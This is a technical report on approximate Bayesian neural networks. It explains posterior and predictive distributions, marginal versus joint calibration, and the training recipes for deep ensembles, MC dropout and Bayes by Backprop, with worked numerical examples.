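# Ensembles, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and SGMCMC compared: marginal and joint calibration of approximate Bayesian neural networks

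## What a Bayesian neural network predicts, for one input and for several

A neural network classifier turns an input, such as a photograph, into a probability for each possible label. The probabilities depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts to fit a set of labelled examples. Ordinary training produces one setting of the weights, although many other settings would fit the examples about as well and give different predictions for inputs unlike those examples. A Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over settings of the weights and averages the predictions they produce.

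Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a network of useful size, so practitioners approximate it, most often with deep ensembles, MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop or stochastic-gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo (SGMCMC). *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compared these four methods and others on artificial classification problems. The four scored almost alike when they predicted one label at a time, but SGMCMC did clearly better than the other three when they predicted ten labels together. The results can differ because a prediction for several labels depends on a property of the distribution over networks that doesn't affect a prediction for one label.

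### Prior, posterior and predictive distribution

The Bayesian recipe, which Jospin, Laga and colleagues (2020), in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks*, set out for practitioners, starts from two ingredients. The prior $p(\theta)$ states how plausible each setting $\theta$ of the weights is before any data arrive; a common choice is a bell curve centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood $p(D\mid\theta)$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to the labels in the training data $D$. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior, the distribution over networks that the prior and the data together justify:

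$$p(\theta\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The denominator $p(D)$, called the evidence, is the likelihood averaged over the whole prior. To predict the label $y$ of a new input $x$, one averages the predictions of all networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the predictive distribution:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

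The evidence and the predictive distribution are both integrals over all the network's weights, and neither has a closed form. They are also hard to approximate, because a modern network has millions of weights and its posterior has many separate peaks. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling algorithm that draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. A single sample could take tens of thousands of passes through the training data, and the work was spread over 512 specialised processors. Even so, the distributions of some weights differed between runs, although the runs' predictions mostly agreed.

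Sampling has since become much faster. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once ordinary training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training did, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. The examples they collect range from an image classifier with 11 million weights to a language model in which 218 million of 8 billion weights were sampled. They advocate sampling, and the samplers they favour can approximate the posterior well but not exactly, because they skip the correction step that would make the result exact in the long run. In high dimensions, that step rejects nearly every proposal.

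The approximate methods all replace the integral with a plain average over a finite collection of networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_M$, but they obtain those networks differently. A deep ensemble, the method of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), is several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. MC dropout uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, at prediction time as well, and each random pattern of missing units counts as a separate network. Bayes by Backprop, introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (2015), learns a mean and standard deviation for every weight and draws networks from the resulting normal distributions. SGMCMC updates the weights with noisy gradient steps on small batches of data and keeps some of the settings it visits as samples.

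All four methods can produce a distribution that differs from the posterior. According to Sommer and Rügamer, deep ensembles match the posterior only in special cases. Izmailov and colleagues describe standard SGMCMC as fundamentally biased, because it omits the correction that would make sampling exact and because small batches distort the distribution it samples from.

### Marginal and joint predictions

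A marginal prediction gives probabilities to the labels of one input. With $M$ networks it is

$$\hat P(y\mid x)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p(y\mid x,\theta_m)$$

A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of labels for several inputs. The number of labels predicted together is its order, written $\tau$, so a marginal prediction has order 1. For a fixed network the labels are independent draws, and their probabilities multiply. The average over networks comes after the multiplication:

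$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau\mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_m)$$

*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) points out that a conventional network has only one setting of the weights, so its joint prediction is the product of its marginal predictions. With several networks, multiplying each network's predictions across the inputs and then averaging over the networks generally gives a different result from averaging first and then multiplying.

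Two networks each classify two photographs as showing a cat or a dog. The first network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for both photographs, and the second gives it 0.1 for both. Averaging the networks gives a marginal prediction of 0.5 for each photograph. The joint probability of two cats is (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) / 2 = 0.41, not the 0.25 that multiplying the marginals would give. Two dogs also get 0.41, and each mixed result gets 0.09. If we swap the networks' predictions for the second photograph only, the marginals are still 0.5, but two cats now have a probability of 0.09 and each mixed result gets 0.41. For two binary labels, the gap between the joint probability and the product of the marginals is exactly the covariance of the networks' predictions. The marginals don't determine this covariance, which measures how far the predictions for the two photographs rise and fall together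 from one network to the next.

### Two coins

Osband and colleagues motivated their benchmark with a simple example of two coins. One is known to be fair. The other always lands on the same side, but that side is unknown and equally likely to be heads or tails. The posterior for the first coin puts all its probability on a bias of ½, while the posterior for the second puts half on a bias of 0 and half on a bias of 1.

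| Outcome | Coin known to be fair | Coin that always lands the same way |
|---|---|---|
| One toss: heads | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One toss: tails | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two tosses: heads, heads | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Two tosses: heads, tails | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two tosses: tails, heads | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two tosses: tails, tails | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The figures for the second coin follow from the joint formula. Two heads have probability 1 if the bias is 1 and probability 0 if the bias is 0, and these average to 0.5. Heads followed by tails is impossible under either bias.

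The difference grows with the number of tosses. *From Predictions to Decisions* (Wen, Osband and colleagues, 2021) compares two forecasters who each give tails a probability of one third. One believes the tosses are independent. The other believes the coin always lands the same way, with a one-in-three chance that it always lands tails. The first forecaster gives ten tails in a row a probability of 1 in 59,049, while the second still gives it 1 in 3.

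Separate coin tosses, or the labels of separate photographs, would not depend on one another if we fully knew the process that produces them. Wen and colleagues attribute the dependence between labels to our ignorance of that process, because each label is evidence about the process and therefore about the other labels.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty about the next toss of the fair coin is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the outcomes, so more data would not reduce it. Uncertainty about the other coin is epistemic. It comes from lack of knowledge, and here a single toss removes all of it.

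For a label with two values the split has a simple form. Write $p$ for the probability that one network gives to the label and $\bar p$ for the average over networks. Then

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\text{average of }p(1-p)+\text{variance of }p$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second is the epistemic part. Both coins have a total of 0.25, which is all aleatoric for the fair coin and all epistemic for the other. The two networks that gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 fall in between, with 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic. For two labels of the same input, the epistemic variance equals the joint probability minus the product of the marginals, which for these networks is 0.41 − 0.25 = 0.16. A joint prediction therefore shows how much of the uncertainty is removable under the model.

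Researchers don't all agree on these definitions. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, considered a case just like the always-same coin, in which only the probabilities 0 and 1 remain possible. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between models would call it maximal here, while those who define it by how many models remain plausible would call it close to minimal, since only two are left. In this report, epistemic uncertainty means uncertainty that more data would reduce, so it is maximal in this case.

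A model's split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is only an estimate. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that in a popular version of the split, which uses entropy instead of variance, the part labelled epistemic can be a poor guide to how much uncertainty more data would remove, when data is limited. Calibration is how well a model's stated uncertainty matches the world.

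### Calibration for one label and for combinations

A predictor has marginal calibration if its probabilities agree with observed frequencies for single labels. Among all the inputs for which it gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, about 70% should show cats. This requirement is modest, because a predictor can meet it perfectly by giving every photograph a probability of "cat" equal to the overall share of cats. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a calibrated forecast of 50% heads. The coin may be fair, or it may come from a mixture of oppositely biased coins that the predictor cannot tell apart.

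Joint calibration requires the same agreement for combinations of labels. If a predictor gives "cat, cat" a probability of 0.41 for many pairs of photographs, about 41% of those pairs should show two cats. To be jointly calibrated, a predictor needs the right dependence between labels as well as the right marginals.

Repeated labels for one input illustrate the difference. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) describes a hypothetical model that reads X-rays and gives a 50% probability that a patient needs a cast. The scans that receive this figure may all be ambiguous, or half may be clear cases for a cast and half clear cases against. With one doctor's verdict per scan, both situations produce an even split of labels, so no amount of such data can distinguish them. Two independent verdicts per scan can distinguish them, because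 ambiguous scans yield all four combinations equally often, whereas two doctors looking at a clear case always agree. Johnson and colleagues proved the general result that a model's predictions for pairs of labels are calibrated exactly when it gives the correct mean and variance of the true probabilities among the inputs it treats alike.

The standard methods do not guarantee this. In a constructed example, Johnson and colleagues trained an ensemble on plentiful data from a pattern too complex for its networks to fit. The networks converged on the same wrong answer, so the ensemble showed little epistemic uncertainty. Johnson and colleagues and Ahdritz and colleagues, who all work outside the DeepMind team behind the Neural Testbed, reach the same view of why marginal calibration is not enough.

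Direct tests of joint calibration remain rare, mainly because they need more than one label per input. Most datasets have only one, and some outcomes, such as what happens to a patient, occur only once. Where two labels per input exist, the check is becoming practical. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues, 2026) showed that after adding a little noise to a model's outputs, one can estimate the calibration error for pairs almost as efficiently as the ordinary calibration error.

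### Log loss, the usual measure

Most papers on joint predictions measure their quality by log loss rather than calibration. The log loss of a prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, $-\ln\hat P(y)$ for one label and $-\ln\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)$ for several, so lower is better. Suppose a coin always lands on the same side, which is equally likely to be heads or tails. On one toss, the correct description and the belief that the coin is fair both score ln 2, or 0.69. On ten tosses, the correct description still scores 0.69, while the belief in a fair coin scores 6.93. If the coin is in fact fair, the belief that it always lands the same way gives probability zero to any sequence with both heads and tails, so the loss becomes infinite once both have come up.

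Log loss measures more than calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard division of expected log loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, which measures how poorly the predictions separate the classes. For example, suppose two calibrated predictors classify a balanced set of cats and dogs. If one always assigns "cat" a probability of 50%, and the other assigns it 90% or 10% and favours the correct class nine times in ten, their log losses are 0.69 and 0.33. A lower joint log loss can therefore reflect better joint calibration, sharper predictions or both, so published claims about "joint calibration" that rest on log loss alone may partly or wholly reflect sharper predictions.

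There are still good practical reasons for choosing log loss. Estimating calibration error usually means sorting predictions into bins and comparing frequencies. Berta and colleagues note that these estimates are biased even for single labels, and that estimation gets harder as the number of classes grows. Ten labels with ten possible values each have ten billion combinations, but log loss requires only the probability of the combination that occurred.

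By the rules of probability, the joint log loss on two labels is the loss on the first plus the loss on the second after the model has taken the first into account. If two methods make identical marginal predictions, any difference in their joint log loss must come from how their collections of networks shift once the first label is known.

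## Training deep ensembles and MC dropout

Deep ensembles and MC dropout both use ordinary training, with few changes to the code. MC dropout takes less compute to train because it needs only one network. The two methods produce very different distributions over networks.

### The deep ensemble recipe

Each member of a deep ensemble is an ordinary classifier. It minimises the log loss on the training data plus a penalty on large weights, known as weight decay. With $N$ training examples and a decay coefficient $\lambda$, the loss is

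$$L(\theta)=-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)+\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw $M$ independent sets of random starting weights.
2. From each set, run gradient descent on $L$ over the whole training set, shuffling the examples separately for each network.
3. Keep all $M$ trained networks.
4. Average their predicted probabilities with equal weight. For a joint prediction, multiply each network's probabilities across the inputs before averaging.

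The members never interact, so they can train in parallel, but training and prediction both take $M$ times as much computation as for one network. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* and recommended five members by default. To smooth the predictions, they suggested optionally adding copies of the training inputs shifted by 1% of their range in a direction that raises the loss. They trained every member on the full training set because resampling the data for each member gave worse results in their experiments.

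Weight decay corresponds to a prior that gives every weight a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. If $\lambda=1/(2N\sigma^2)$, the negative log posterior divided by $N$ equals $L(\theta)$ plus a constant, so each trained member is at a local maximum of the posterior. To keep the same prior as the dataset grows, $\lambda$ must shrink in proportion to $1/N$. The Neural Testbed scaled its weight decay this way and tried multipliers from 0.0001 to 100.

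### Why different starting weights give different networks

The loss of a neural network has many minima, and gradient descent settles in one it can reach downhill from its starting point. If the loss had only one minimum, every member would converge to the same weights and the ensemble would behave like one network.

Networks with different weights can make the same predictions. For example, reordering the units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. An ensemble helps only when its members compute different functions, which fit the training examples about equally well but differ on other inputs. The loss has no term that rewards such differences. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that random initialization and shuffling the data were enough for good performance, but they measured performance on one input at a time. Osband and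 colleagues reported that deep ensembles were no better than a single network at joint predictions in the Neural Testbed.

### Is a deep ensemble Bayesian?

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative. They argued that Bayesian averaging assumes one of the candidate models is true and uses the data to find it. An ensemble combines models, so it may do better when none of the candidates is true.

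Other researchers regard the ensemble as a rough approximation to the posterior. Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, write it as

$$q(\theta)=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\delta(\theta-\theta_m)$$

where $\delta$ denotes a point that carries all of its share of the probability. Putting this $q$ in place of the posterior in the predictive integral gives exactly the ensemble's average. The two camps therefore agree on the algorithm, and what remains in dispute is how closely $q$ resembles the posterior.

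The ensemble distribution $q$ differs from the posterior in two ways. First, it gives each member weight $1/M$, although the posterior may put far more probability around one peak than another. How often training reaches a given peak also depends on the initialisation and the optimiser, which are not part of Bayes' rule. Second, $q$ has no spread around each peak, whereas the posterior includes nearby networks that fit almost as well.

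Jordahn and colleagues tested whether the missing spread matters. They trained 30 networks for each combination of dataset and architecture, using image, sentence-sentiment and molecular-property data. From these they built ensembles of 2 to 20 members, with and without an approximate distribution around each member. The added spread usually improved a single network, but at 20 members the plain ensembles had better log loss in almost every comparison, with slight exceptions on the molecular data. The added spread helped a little on inputs unlike the training data, but often made predictions on familiar inputs worse. These results are all for marginal predictions, so they don't show whether spread around each peak would improve joint predictions.

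### What more members buy

In the same experiments, log loss improved on every dataset as the ensembles grew. The Neural Testbed tried 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 members and also found that larger ensembles did better, but gains beyond 10 were within the margin of error. Ten members is therefore a reasonable starting point, but harder problems may need more, because the testbed's problems have only two input dimensions and its networks are small.

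An ensemble gives any combination of labels at least $1/M$ times the probability given by the best of its $M$ members. Including poor members can therefore raise its joint log loss above the best member's by at most $\ln M$, which is 1.61 for five members and 2.30 for ten, however many labels are predicted together. A larger ensemble is more likely to contain a network that predicts all the labels well, but only if the extra members differ from the existing ones.

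### The MC dropout recipe

Dropout, which began as a way to prevent overfitting, sets each unit's output to zero with probability $p$, the dropout rate. The pattern of surviving units is called a mask. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed treating each masked network as a sample from an approximate posterior. (They write $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit, so their formulas have $p$ where those below have $1-p$.)

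1. Choose the dropout rate $p$, the layers to which it applies and a length scale $l$, which sets the weight decay. For classification, $\lambda=(1-p)\,l^2/(2N)$.
2. At each training step, draw a new mask for every example, compute the log loss of the masked network and update the weights using the same mask.
3. After training, draw $M$ masks. Each one, applied to the trained weights, gives a network $\theta_m$.
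4. Average the predictions of these networks as for an ensemble.

The length scale $l$ expresses a prior belief about how quickly the function changes with its input. The prior standard deviation of a weight is $1/l$, so a short length scale allows large weights and rapidly varying functions and gives weak weight decay, while a long one favours smooth functions. Gal and Ghahramani used dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 in their regression experiments. The Neural Testbed tried rates from 0 to 0.9, length scales of 1, 3 and 10, and networks of two or three layers. The theory places dropout before every layer of weights, and omitting it from a layer amounts to treating that layer's weights as known exactly.

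MC dropout trains only one network, and its $M$ prediction passes can run in parallel. In one demonstration, Gal and Ghahramani used about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa, Hawaii. Far beyond the range of the data, a network with ordinary dropout predicted an absurd value with high confidence. With MC dropout, the same network's prediction was still absurd, but the samples varied widely, which indicated that the prediction was unreliable.

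A network with $K$ units subject to dropout has $2^K$ possible masks, so two hidden layers of 50 units give $2^{100}$ networks, all sharing one set of trained weights. *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021) gives an example with two weights. In it, MC dropout always puts its probability on four points, one for each mask, whether the true posterior has one peak or two, so the number of peaks does not depend on the data.

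### The variational argument and its gap

Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions $q$. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over samples from $q$, where $p$ is the distribution to be approximated. Minimising the divergence from the posterior is equivalent to minimising

$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\ln p(y_n\mid x_n,\theta)\big]+\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)$$

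The first term is the average log loss of networks drawn from $q$, and the second penalises distance from the prior. Gal and Ghahramani chose $q$ to be the distribution of randomly masked networks. Drawing one mask per example then gives an unbiased estimate of the first term. For wide layers, they approximated the second term by $(1-p)\,l^2/2$ times the sum of the squared weights, plus terms that don't depend on the weights. Dividing everything by $N$ gives the ordinary dropout loss with the weight decay in step 1. Anyone who had trained a network with dropout and suitable weight decay had therefore already carried out this approximate inference. (Formally, the target is the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that they approximate by a network with random weights.)

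The second term is the difficult one. Gal and Ghahramani made the divergence finite by adding a little normal noise to the masked weights, and noted in their appendix that the divergence goes to infinity as the noise shrinks to zero. They proposed fixing the noise at a level so small that a computer would treat it as zero.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, explained the problem and partly fixed it. Without noise, $q$ puts all its probability on a set of weights to which a normal prior gives probability zero, so the KL divergence is undefined. They proved that the KL divergence minus a growing constant has a well-defined limit as the noise shrinks, and called this limit the quasi-KL divergence. Its gradients with respect to the weights match those of Gal and Ghahramani's loss, so the training algorithm needs no change. However, the standard variational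 objective provides a lower bound on the evidence, which practitioners can use to compare priors, and the quasi-KL version does not. Choosing the length scale on held-out data is therefore safer than choosing it by optimising the training objective.

In *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017) made a more severe criticism of a variant that multiplies units by normally distributed noise and uses a prior proportional to $1/|w|$ for each weight $w$. That prior has infinite total probability, and they proved that the resulting posterior generally does too, so there is no meaningful posterior to approximate. This result doesn't apply to MC dropout with on/off masks and a normal prior, because its posterior is proper.

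### One weight, ten examples or ten thousand

Osband raised a different objection in 2016: with a fixed dropout rate, the distribution does not narrow as data accumulate. A model with one weight shows why. Let $v$ be the trained weight. A random mask leaves it at $v$ with probability $1-p$ and sets it to 0 with probability $p$, so its mean is $w=(1-p)v$ and its standard deviation is

$$|v|\sqrt{p(1-p)}=|w|\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

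This formula does not include the number of examples. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the spread is a third of $|w|$, and at 0.5 it equals $|w|$.

Suppose the model has to estimate a constant from observations with noise of standard deviation 1. The prior for the constant is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the observations average 2. The posterior and the dropout solution can both be worked out exactly:

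| | 10 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior standard deviation | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Dropout spread at a fixed rate of 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The dropout spread even grows slightly as $N$ rises, because the recipe weakens the weight decay, which moves the trained weight closer to 2. With 10,000 examples averaging 2, one in ten masked networks still predicts 0.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, restated the objection as a lemma that, for a fixed dropout rate and a fixed penalty on the weights, duplicating the whole dataset leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This follows because duplication does not change the average loss. The same reasoning applies to a deep ensemble with fixed weight decay, so the problem is not specific to dropout. The one-weight model shows a defect that is more specific to dropout,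 which is that random masks keep producing disagreement even where the data determine the answer, whereas new examples push ensemble members towards agreement there.

The formula does not apply directly to a large network. Many units contribute to each output, so their random omissions partly cancel, and training can make units redundant. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) still accepted the basic criticism in *Concrete Dropout*. They wrote that a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which stops it from fitting the data.

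### Does tuning or learning the rate help?

The standard reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. The simplest method is to try several rates and keep the one with the lowest log loss on held-out examples. This takes a lot of compute for large networks, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of layers that have their own rate, and the search must be repeated as data accumulate. The search also usually relies on marginal log loss, which does not measure how predictions for different inputs vary together.

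*Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal's 2016 thesis, included a procedure for optimising the rate, and Gal and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method. They replaced each on/off mask value with a number between 0 and 1 that usually falls near one of the ends. This number changes smoothly with $p$, so gradient descent can adjust the rate along with the weights. The loss needs an extra term for each layer,

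$$-\frac{K}{N}H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

where $K$ is the number of units to which the layer's dropout applies. It pushes the rate towards 0.5, most strongly in wide layers, and weakens as the dataset grows.

Gal and colleagues tested this on noisy points from a straight line, using three hidden layers of 1,024 units. The learned dropout rates were near 0.5 in every layer with 10 examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the disagreement between sampled functions also fell. Dropout with a learned rate therefore does respond to the amount of data, contrary to the claim that dropout ignores it, but the rates changed only modestly. The factor $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ fell from about 1 to between 0.5 and 0.8, while the posterior standard deviation in the one-weight model falls thirtyfold for the same increase in data. Any further reduction in disagreement has to come from changes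 in the weights and from averaging across units.

In the one-weight model, learning the rate produces the opposite error. With only 10 examples, minimising the same loss over $p$ gives a rate of about 0.00000001 and a spread of 0.0002, compared with 0.30 for the posterior. The mask's only alternative is a weight of 0, which is implausible given ten observations averaging 2. Learning therefore drives the rate almost to zero, although the posterior still allows values such as 1.6 and 2.0, which no mask can produce.

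Learned rates thus make the spread depend on the data but do not ensure that it is the right size. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer similarly pointed out that the method comes with no guarantee about its error relative to exact inference. The Neural Testbed provides only a partial test, because it tuned the dropout rate over a grid but did not include learned rates. Even with tuning, MC dropout did no better than a single network at joint predictions.

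### One mask for the whole batch

Standard dropout code draws a new mask for every input in a batch. This is correct during training, because the loss is a sum over examples and each term has its own average over masks. Doing the same for joint predictions is a common error that removes all dependence between the labels. A joint prediction is an average of products, and every factor in a product must come from the same network. Gal and colleagues explain that each randomly masked set of weights corresponds to one function drawn from the distribution, and that this function has to be evaluated on all the inputs.

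If every input gets its own mask, the networks $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_\tau$ inside the product are independent draws, and the average becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_t)\right]=\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}\mathbb{E}\big[p(y_t\mid x_t,\theta_t)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the product of the marginal predictions, which is what a single conventional network would give. Suppose half the masks give "cat" a probability of 0.9 for each of ten photographs and the other half give it 0.1. The probability that all ten are cats is 0.17 if the same mask is used for every photograph, but 0.001 if a new mask is drawn for each. If all ten do show cats, drawing new masks raises the joint log loss from 1.75 to 6.93. The marginal predictions are 0.5 either way, so no test on single labels would reveal the mistake.

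One can avoid it by drawing the $M$ masks once, storing them or their random seeds, and applying each mask to every input in the joint prediction, including inputs in separate batches. To check the implementation, one can put the same photograph into a batch twice. The two outputs should be identical on every pass, and both should generally change when the mask changes.

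## Training with Bayes by Backprop and SGMCMC

In MC dropout, sampled networks can differ only in which units are switched off. Bayes by Backprop learns a separate spread for every weight, so the data can determine how far each one varies. SGMCMC assumes no particular shape for the distribution over the weights.

### The Bayes by Backprop objective

Bayes by Backprop approximates the posterior by a distribution $q$ in which every weight is normal and independent of all the others. Each weight has its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, so there are twice as many parameters to learn as in an ordinary network. Training minimises the KL divergence of $q$ from the posterior. Substituting Bayes' rule into the definition of the divergence gives

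$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta\mid D)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\Vert\,p(\theta)\big)-\mathbb{E}_q\big[\ln p(D\mid\theta)\big]+\ln p(D)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, so minimising the other two is enough. This is the same objective as for MC dropout. The divergence from the prior is called the complexity cost, and the expected log loss on the training data is called the likelihood cost. Here the complexity cost is finite because $q$ is normal.

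The likelihood cost is an average over $q$, which itself changes during training. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* handles this by separating the randomness from the parameters. Each weight is computed as

$$w=\mu+\sigma z,\qquad \sigma=\ln(1+e^{\rho}),\qquad z\sim\mathcal N(0,1)$$

The algorithm adjusts $\rho$ instead of $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ then stays positive whatever value $\rho$ takes. For a fixed $z$, the weight changes smoothly with $\mu$ and $\rho$, so backpropagation can find the gradients. One training step on the full dataset goes as follows:

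1. Draw a fresh $z$ for every weight and compute $w$.
2. Run the network with these weights and compute $h(w)=-\ln p(D\mid w)-\ln p(w)$.
3. Use backpropagation to find $g$, the derivative of $h$ with respect to each weight.
4. The gradient for $\mu$ is $g$. The gradient for $\sigma$ is $gz-1/\sigma$, and multiplying it by $1/(1+e^{-\rho})$ gives the gradient for $\rho$.
5. Move $\mu$ and $\rho$ a small distance against their gradients.

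Suppose a weight has $\mu=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.2$, and the draw is $z=1.5$, so $w=0.8$. If $g=2$, the gradient is $2$ for $\mu$ and $2 \times 1.5 - 5 = -2$ for $\sigma$. With a learning rate of 0.01, the mean falls to 0.48 and the standard deviation rises to about 0.2007.

The term $-1/\sigma$ always widens the distribution. The term $gz$, averaged over many draws, equals $\sigma$ times the average curvature of $h$ along that weight. The two terms cancel on average when $\sigma^2$ is one divided by this average curvature, so a weight that the data determine closely gets a narrow distribution.

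Joint prediction requires using each sampled set of weights for every input, as with dropout masks. Some training code draws separate noise for each example to reduce gradient variance, and this must be turned off at prediction time.

### The prior and the weight on the complexity cost

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* recommends a prior that mixes two normal distributions, both centred on zero:

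$$p(w)=\pi\,\mathcal N(w;0,\sigma_1^2)+(1-\pi)\,\mathcal N(w;0,\sigma_2^2),\qquad \sigma_1>\sigma_2$$

The narrow component holds most weights close to zero, while the wide one lets a few grow large with little penalty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, still describes this prior and gives default standard deviations of 0.1 and 1.5. The KL divergence from the approximate posterior to this mixture has no simple formula, but the training step needs only $\ln p(w)$ at the sampled weights.

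The 2015 paper keeps the prior fixed during training and chooses the prior's parameters by cross-validation. Learning them along with the weights gave worse results. Because there are only a few of these parameters, they adapt within a few steps to the poor initial weights, and the complexity cost then penalizes moving the weights away from their initial values.

Training on small batches requires care with the complexity cost. If an epoch, one pass through the data, consists of $B$ batches, each batch contributes only its share of the likelihood cost, so the complexity cost must be spread over the batches too. The simplest choice gives each batch a weight of $1/B$. Charging the full cost on every batch would count the prior $B$ times and pull the weights far too strongly towards it. The 2015 paper reports good results with the uneven weights

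$$\pi_i=\frac{2^{B-i}}{2^B-1}$$

which put about half of the cost on the first batch of each epoch, a quarter on the second and almost none on the later ones. Both schemes add up to one full complexity cost per epoch. The Neural Testbed also tuned the ratio of the complexity cost to the likelihood cost. Any ratio other than one changes the target, so $q$ no longer approximates the posterior for the stated prior and likelihood.

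### What independent weights lose

A distribution with independent weights is called a mean-field approximation. For example, a model with output $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ might have a posterior in which both weights have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The curvature along one weight with the other held fixed is $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.26$, so the best mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/5.26 = 0.19, the variance it would have if the other weight were known exactly.

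The fit therefore understates the uncertainty at the inputs (1,0) and (0,1), where the output is simply one of the weights. One could repair those two predictions by inflating both variances to 1, but the covariance would still be zero:

| | Posterior | Mean-field fit | Mean-field, variances inflated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at (1,0) and at (0,1) | 1 | 0.19 | 1 |
| Covariance between the two outputs | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
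| Variance at (1,1) | 3.8 | 0.38 | 2 |
| Variance at (1,−1) | 0.2 | 0.38 | 2 |

Suppose an input is labeled "cat" when its output is positive. The posterior and the inflated fit both give "cat" a probability of 0.5 at (1,0) and at (0,1), so their marginal log loss is the same. But the probability that both inputs are cats is 0.43 under the posterior and 0.25 under the inflated fit. If the posterior is right, the expected joint log loss is 1.10 for the posterior and 1.39 for the inflated fit.

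Assuming independent weights can also distort the choice of prior. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, fitted a linear model with 12 features and used the variational bound to learn the prior's standard deviation. A normal approximation with correlated weights recovered the true value of 0.155, while the mean-field version gave 0.092.

### Uncertainty between clusters of data

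If the training inputs form two separate clusters, one would expect more uncertainty in the gap than at the clusters themselves. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved that some mean-field networks cannot express this. The theorem covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Take two points $p$ and $q$ on a line through the origin, on opposite sides of it. At any point $r$ between them that is closer to the origin than both,

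$$\mathrm{Var}[f(r)]\le\mathrm{Var}[f(p)]+\mathrm{Var}[f(q)]$$

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it can be at most 0.14 in the gap. The same bound holds on lines that cross a coordinate plane at right angles. It applies to every mean-field normal distribution over the weights of such a network, so changing the prior or optimiser cannot remove it.

The proof relies on the output weights being independent. For fixed first-layer weights, the output variance is then a sum over hidden units of the output weight's variance times the square of the unit's activation. A squared ReLU is convex in the input, meaning that it never rises above the straight line between two of its points, so the sum is convex too. Correlated output weights would add covariance terms, some of them negative, which could make the variance peak in the gap. For MC dropout with no dropout on the inputs, the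 whole variance is convex, so in the gap it cannot exceed the larger of its values at the two clusters.

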